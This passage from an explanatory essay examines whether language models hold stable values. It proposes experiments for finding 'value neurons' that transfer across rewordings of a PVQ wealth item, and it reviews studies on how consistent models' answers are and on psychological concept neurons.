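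In Case B, 90 per cent transfer means that different neurons do the same job, which suggests that the model spreads the value over many neurons. With 10 per cent transfer, wording-specific mechanisms become the leading explanation, but the researcher should first check that people answer both wordings alike. She should also switch off both lists of neurons together. If this has a far larger effect than the two separate effects combined, each list can compensate for the other, and the low transfer was misleading.

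**Case C.** The estimate of 92 per cent is less encouraging than it looks, because the search repeats only a third of its list even when the wording stays the same. With 90 per cent transfer, the low overlap could come from noise or from a value spread across many neurons. More data would help to distinguish them, because it should raise the overlap if noise is the cause but may hardly change it if thousands of neurons are almost interchangeable. With 10 per cent transfer, the researcher can't conclude much until she has a better search. If more data raised the same-wording overlap to 0.60 and left the overlap between wordings near 0.20, that would show that wording matters.

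### A full experiment on the wealth portrait

No published study has run all these tests on one questionnaire item, but the experiment would be fairly cheap. It could work as follows:

1. Write three versions of the wealth portrait that keep the content of both sentences, and a fourth to hold out of the search. Ask a group of people to rate all four, in random order and some days apart, to check that the meaning stays the same.
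2. Put 400 short neutral passages, about the weather or train times for example, in front of each version. This gives 400 prompts per wording without asking the model to play a role.
3. Split the passages into two halves of 200. For each wording and each half, estimate how much the average rating would change if each neuron were switched off, and keep the top 500 neurons.
4. Compare the lists within and between wordings, always using one half for the first list and the other half for the second. Do the same for value directions.
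5. Switch off each list in turn and measure the effect on every wording, including the held-out one.
6. Repeat all of this with a portrait about tradition that the model gives the same grade as the wealth portrait.

With gradient estimates, the search would need about one forward and one backward pass for each of 1,600 prompts (400 for each of the three wealth portraits and the one tradition portrait). The researcher would then check the top neurons by switching them off.

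Step 5 produces a transfer matrix. The invented example below shows how many grades the average rating falls when the model answers each portrait without the listed neurons.

| Neurons found with | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Held-out wording | Tradition portrait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Rewording 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Rewording 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
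| Tradition portrait | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Random choice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In this example, the wealth neurons affect every wording of the wealth portrait and barely affect the tradition portrait. If the model used different neurons for each wording, only the cells that pair a list of neurons with the wording used to find it would be high. If the search had found neurons for high ratings in general, intervening on the wealth neurons would lower the tradition rating as well.

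The held-out wording matters because a researcher can always find neurons that work for the wordings she used to choose them. She should also set the number of neurons and the standard for success before looking at the results, because with several wordings and many possible cut-offs, one combination is likely to look stable by luck.

Repeating the experiment with the PVQ item about being in charge would show whether any stable neurons belong to power or only to wealth.

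### Can a failed search prove absence?

How much a failed search shows depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a stable representation of wealth. If one exists, her tests will detect it 60 per cent of the time. If none exists, they will still give a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. When the tests find nothing, the chance that a representation exists is

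(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

That chance is lower than before, but far from zero. If the tests detected a representation 95 per cent of the time, the same failure would lower the chance to 5 per cent.

Nobody knows the detection rate for value neurons, but a researcher could estimate it roughly by planting a signal. She could choose a small vector that raises the wealth rating and add it to the residual stream in half of the prompts for each wording. The search should then find the neurons that carry the vector's effect to the answer. If it misses this shared signal, its failure to find a shared value is only weak evidence that none exists. Finding the signal would be less conclusive, because a real value may be more complicated than one vector.

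### How consistent are the answers themselves?

*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) makes a case for relying on behaviour. It says that if a model's answers to a value question differ drastically after changes that preserve the question's meaning, the values they seem to reveal are unreliable. It also notes that people's answers shift with the framing and order of questions. Some inconsistency is therefore compatible with having values.

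The evidence for inconsistency is strongest in small models. Du and colleagues gave four small models the same PVQ prompts ten times and counted the items whose answers changed at least once. They repeated this with the paraphrases and also asked the models for opinions in free text.

| Model | Items with a changed answer, original wording | Items with a changed answer, paraphrases | Items with the same stance in all ten free-text answers |
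|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 100% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 78.5% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 48.5% | 38% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The changes may be small, because a move from "like me" to "somewhat like me" counts as much as a reversal. One change in ten runs is also enough to count an item as unstable. If every item were equally likely to change, Llama-3-8B could reach 77.5 per cent unstable items while giving its usual answer about 86 per cent of the time.

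Mistral-7B never changed its answer when the prompt stayed the same, but after small changes to the prompt it kept its original answer only 20.5 per cent of the time. Choosing among the six grades at random would give about 17 per cent. This looks like how a model would behave if it used different internal mechanisms for different wordings. But the changes that Du and colleagues tested included misspellings and altered answer options as well as paraphrases, so the response format may partly explain the result.

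Larger models seem steadier, at least when researchers average over many items. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tried five versions of each prompt and found that PVQ scores varied by 9.3 per cent, while decisions in everyday scenarios varied by only 2.5 per cent. Translating the questionnaire hardly changed the models' value profiles, with correlations of at least 0.954. But profiles can correlate highly even when scores on single items change or all the scores rise together.

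Decisions may also look more stable than ratings because they offer fewer options. Du and colleagues asked the small models to choose between two actions, then added four more. GLM4-9B never changed its choice when it had two options, but changed it in 58 per cent of scenarios when it had six.

### Do the values fit together?

Another way to look for values is to check whether a model's answers form a human-like pattern. Rozen and colleagues compared the correlations between values in six models with the circular arrangement that Schwartz found in people. With the ordinary questionnaire instructions, the models' patterns were far from the human one, with a misfit of 0.42 to 0.92 (0 is a perfect match). When the instructions told the model to answer as a person with a particular value, such as "protecting the natural environment", the misfit fell to between 0.10 and 0.23.

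Models that have values could still produce the poor result with ordinary instructions, because correlations need variation and the models gave nearly the same answers each time. This test therefore can't distinguish a model with perfectly fixed values from one with no values. It is harder to dismiss the finding that, with the ordinary instructions, the models answered inconsistently on items that measure the same value. GPT-4's priorities also differed from people's. It ranked obedience to rules first and care for those close to it 18th, while people rank them 16th and first.

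The better result with an assigned value is also limited. Rozen and colleagues found that models gave high scores to the assigned value and its neighbours in the circle, and lower scores to values further away. This shows that the models have learned which values go together, but it doesn't show which values they have when none is assigned.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that LLMs do have values. They gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, in 625 situations that varied in economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. They turned the answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values and found that each model's scores moved around a stable centre, which they interpret as its intrinsic values.

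This is the largest study of this topic, but a consistent bias toward one part of the answer scale could also produce a stable centre, regardless of the model's values. Averaging over 242 questions hides inconsistent answers to individual questions, and the study mainly varied the situation rather than the wording of the questions.

The comparison with people is also not like for like. Of the 21 models in the main comparison, 11 varied less than the population of any country. But a country contains many people with different values, whereas each model is a single system in different situations. One person who answered the survey 625 times would probably also vary less than a country.

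The results for power are particularly unclear, which matters because the wealth portrait measures power. Zhang and colleagues list power among the values that situations shift most easily, but they say in their table of interventions that changing it requires further training in both models they tested. They then report that a prompt alone raised the power score of one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.44 to 0.85.

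Together, these studies make it likely that larger models have some stable values, at least if a value is a broad tendency in the answers. They give much less reason to expect a stable answer to a single PVQ item from the 7- to 9-billion-parameter models that most searches for value neurons use. A search that targets one item's rating could therefore fail even if the model's average answers are quite consistent.

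### Stable neurons may only track the topic

Conversely, finding the same neurons under every wording would not show that they represent the model's own values. A neuron can be stable because it responds to any sentence about wealth, whether or not the model values wealth. It may not even respond to the topic. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, one of the neurons listed for achievement, supposedly shared by both kinds of value expression, responds to common words such as articles and prepositions, which would appear in any English rewording.

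The PVQ makes this problem worse because each item describes another person. For example, "It is important to him to be rich" describes someone who wants wealth. A neuron that represents the idea of wanting wealth could be active for every paraphrase, even if the model then answered "not like me at all".

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, show that recognising a concept can be very different from controlling an answer. They asked the model to name the trait described by each of the 60 statements in a Big Five personality questionnaire, rather than to rate itself. In Llama-3-8B, they looked for neurons that were more active for statements about one trait than for statements about the other four.

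They then raised the activations of the neurons for a target trait and lowered those for the statement's real trait. In layer 16, they edited the top 30 per cent of neurons for each trait, or about 4,300. A linear probe that had identified the real trait before the edit now classified the statement as the target trait in more than 80 per cent of trials for some traits.

This success is unsurprising given the method. The researchers set each target neuron close to its highest level for statements about the target trait (the 99th percentile), and the probe had learned to recognise traits from the same 60 statements. The result shows that these neurons can change a probe's output, but it provides little evidence about whether the model uses the information.

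The edits had much less effect on the model's own answers. When Harada and Hamada edited only layer 16, the model almost never named the target trait. They then edited the top 30 per cent of neurons across the whole model, about 138,000 for each trait, but the success rate reached only around 50 per cent for extraversion, the best case. Edits meant to produce "agreeableness" or "negative emotionality" often produced "extraversion" instead, and the effects for the other two traits were small.

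Harada and Hamada describe this as a gap between control over representations and control over behaviour. A researcher studying value neurons therefore can't use a probe as a substitute for the model's ratings, because changing a set of neurons might shift the probe's output under every wording and still leave the model's answers almost unchanged.

Naming a trait is also different from having it. The questionnaire describes both ends of each trait, so "Is outgoing, sociable" and "Tends to be quiet" are both about extraversion. Neurons that respond to both statements can help the model name the trait, but they can't determine whether it describes itself as outgoing or quiet. So even perfect control over the trait names would not have shown that the edits changed the model's personality.

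A researcher could test value neurons for the same problem by asking three questions about the wealth portrait:

- Which goal does this portrait describe?
- How much is this person like Anna, who has just turned down a better-paid job to keep her free time?
- How much is this person like you?

A neuron for the topic of wealth should mainly affect the first answer. A neuron that represents how much somebody wants wealth should affect both the model's rating of itself and its rating for Anna. Only a neuron that changes the model's rating of itself without changing the other two answers would be good evidence of the model's own stand on wealth. Neurons found by having a model play different characters seem more likely to fail this test, because the search selects neurons that track what a character wants.
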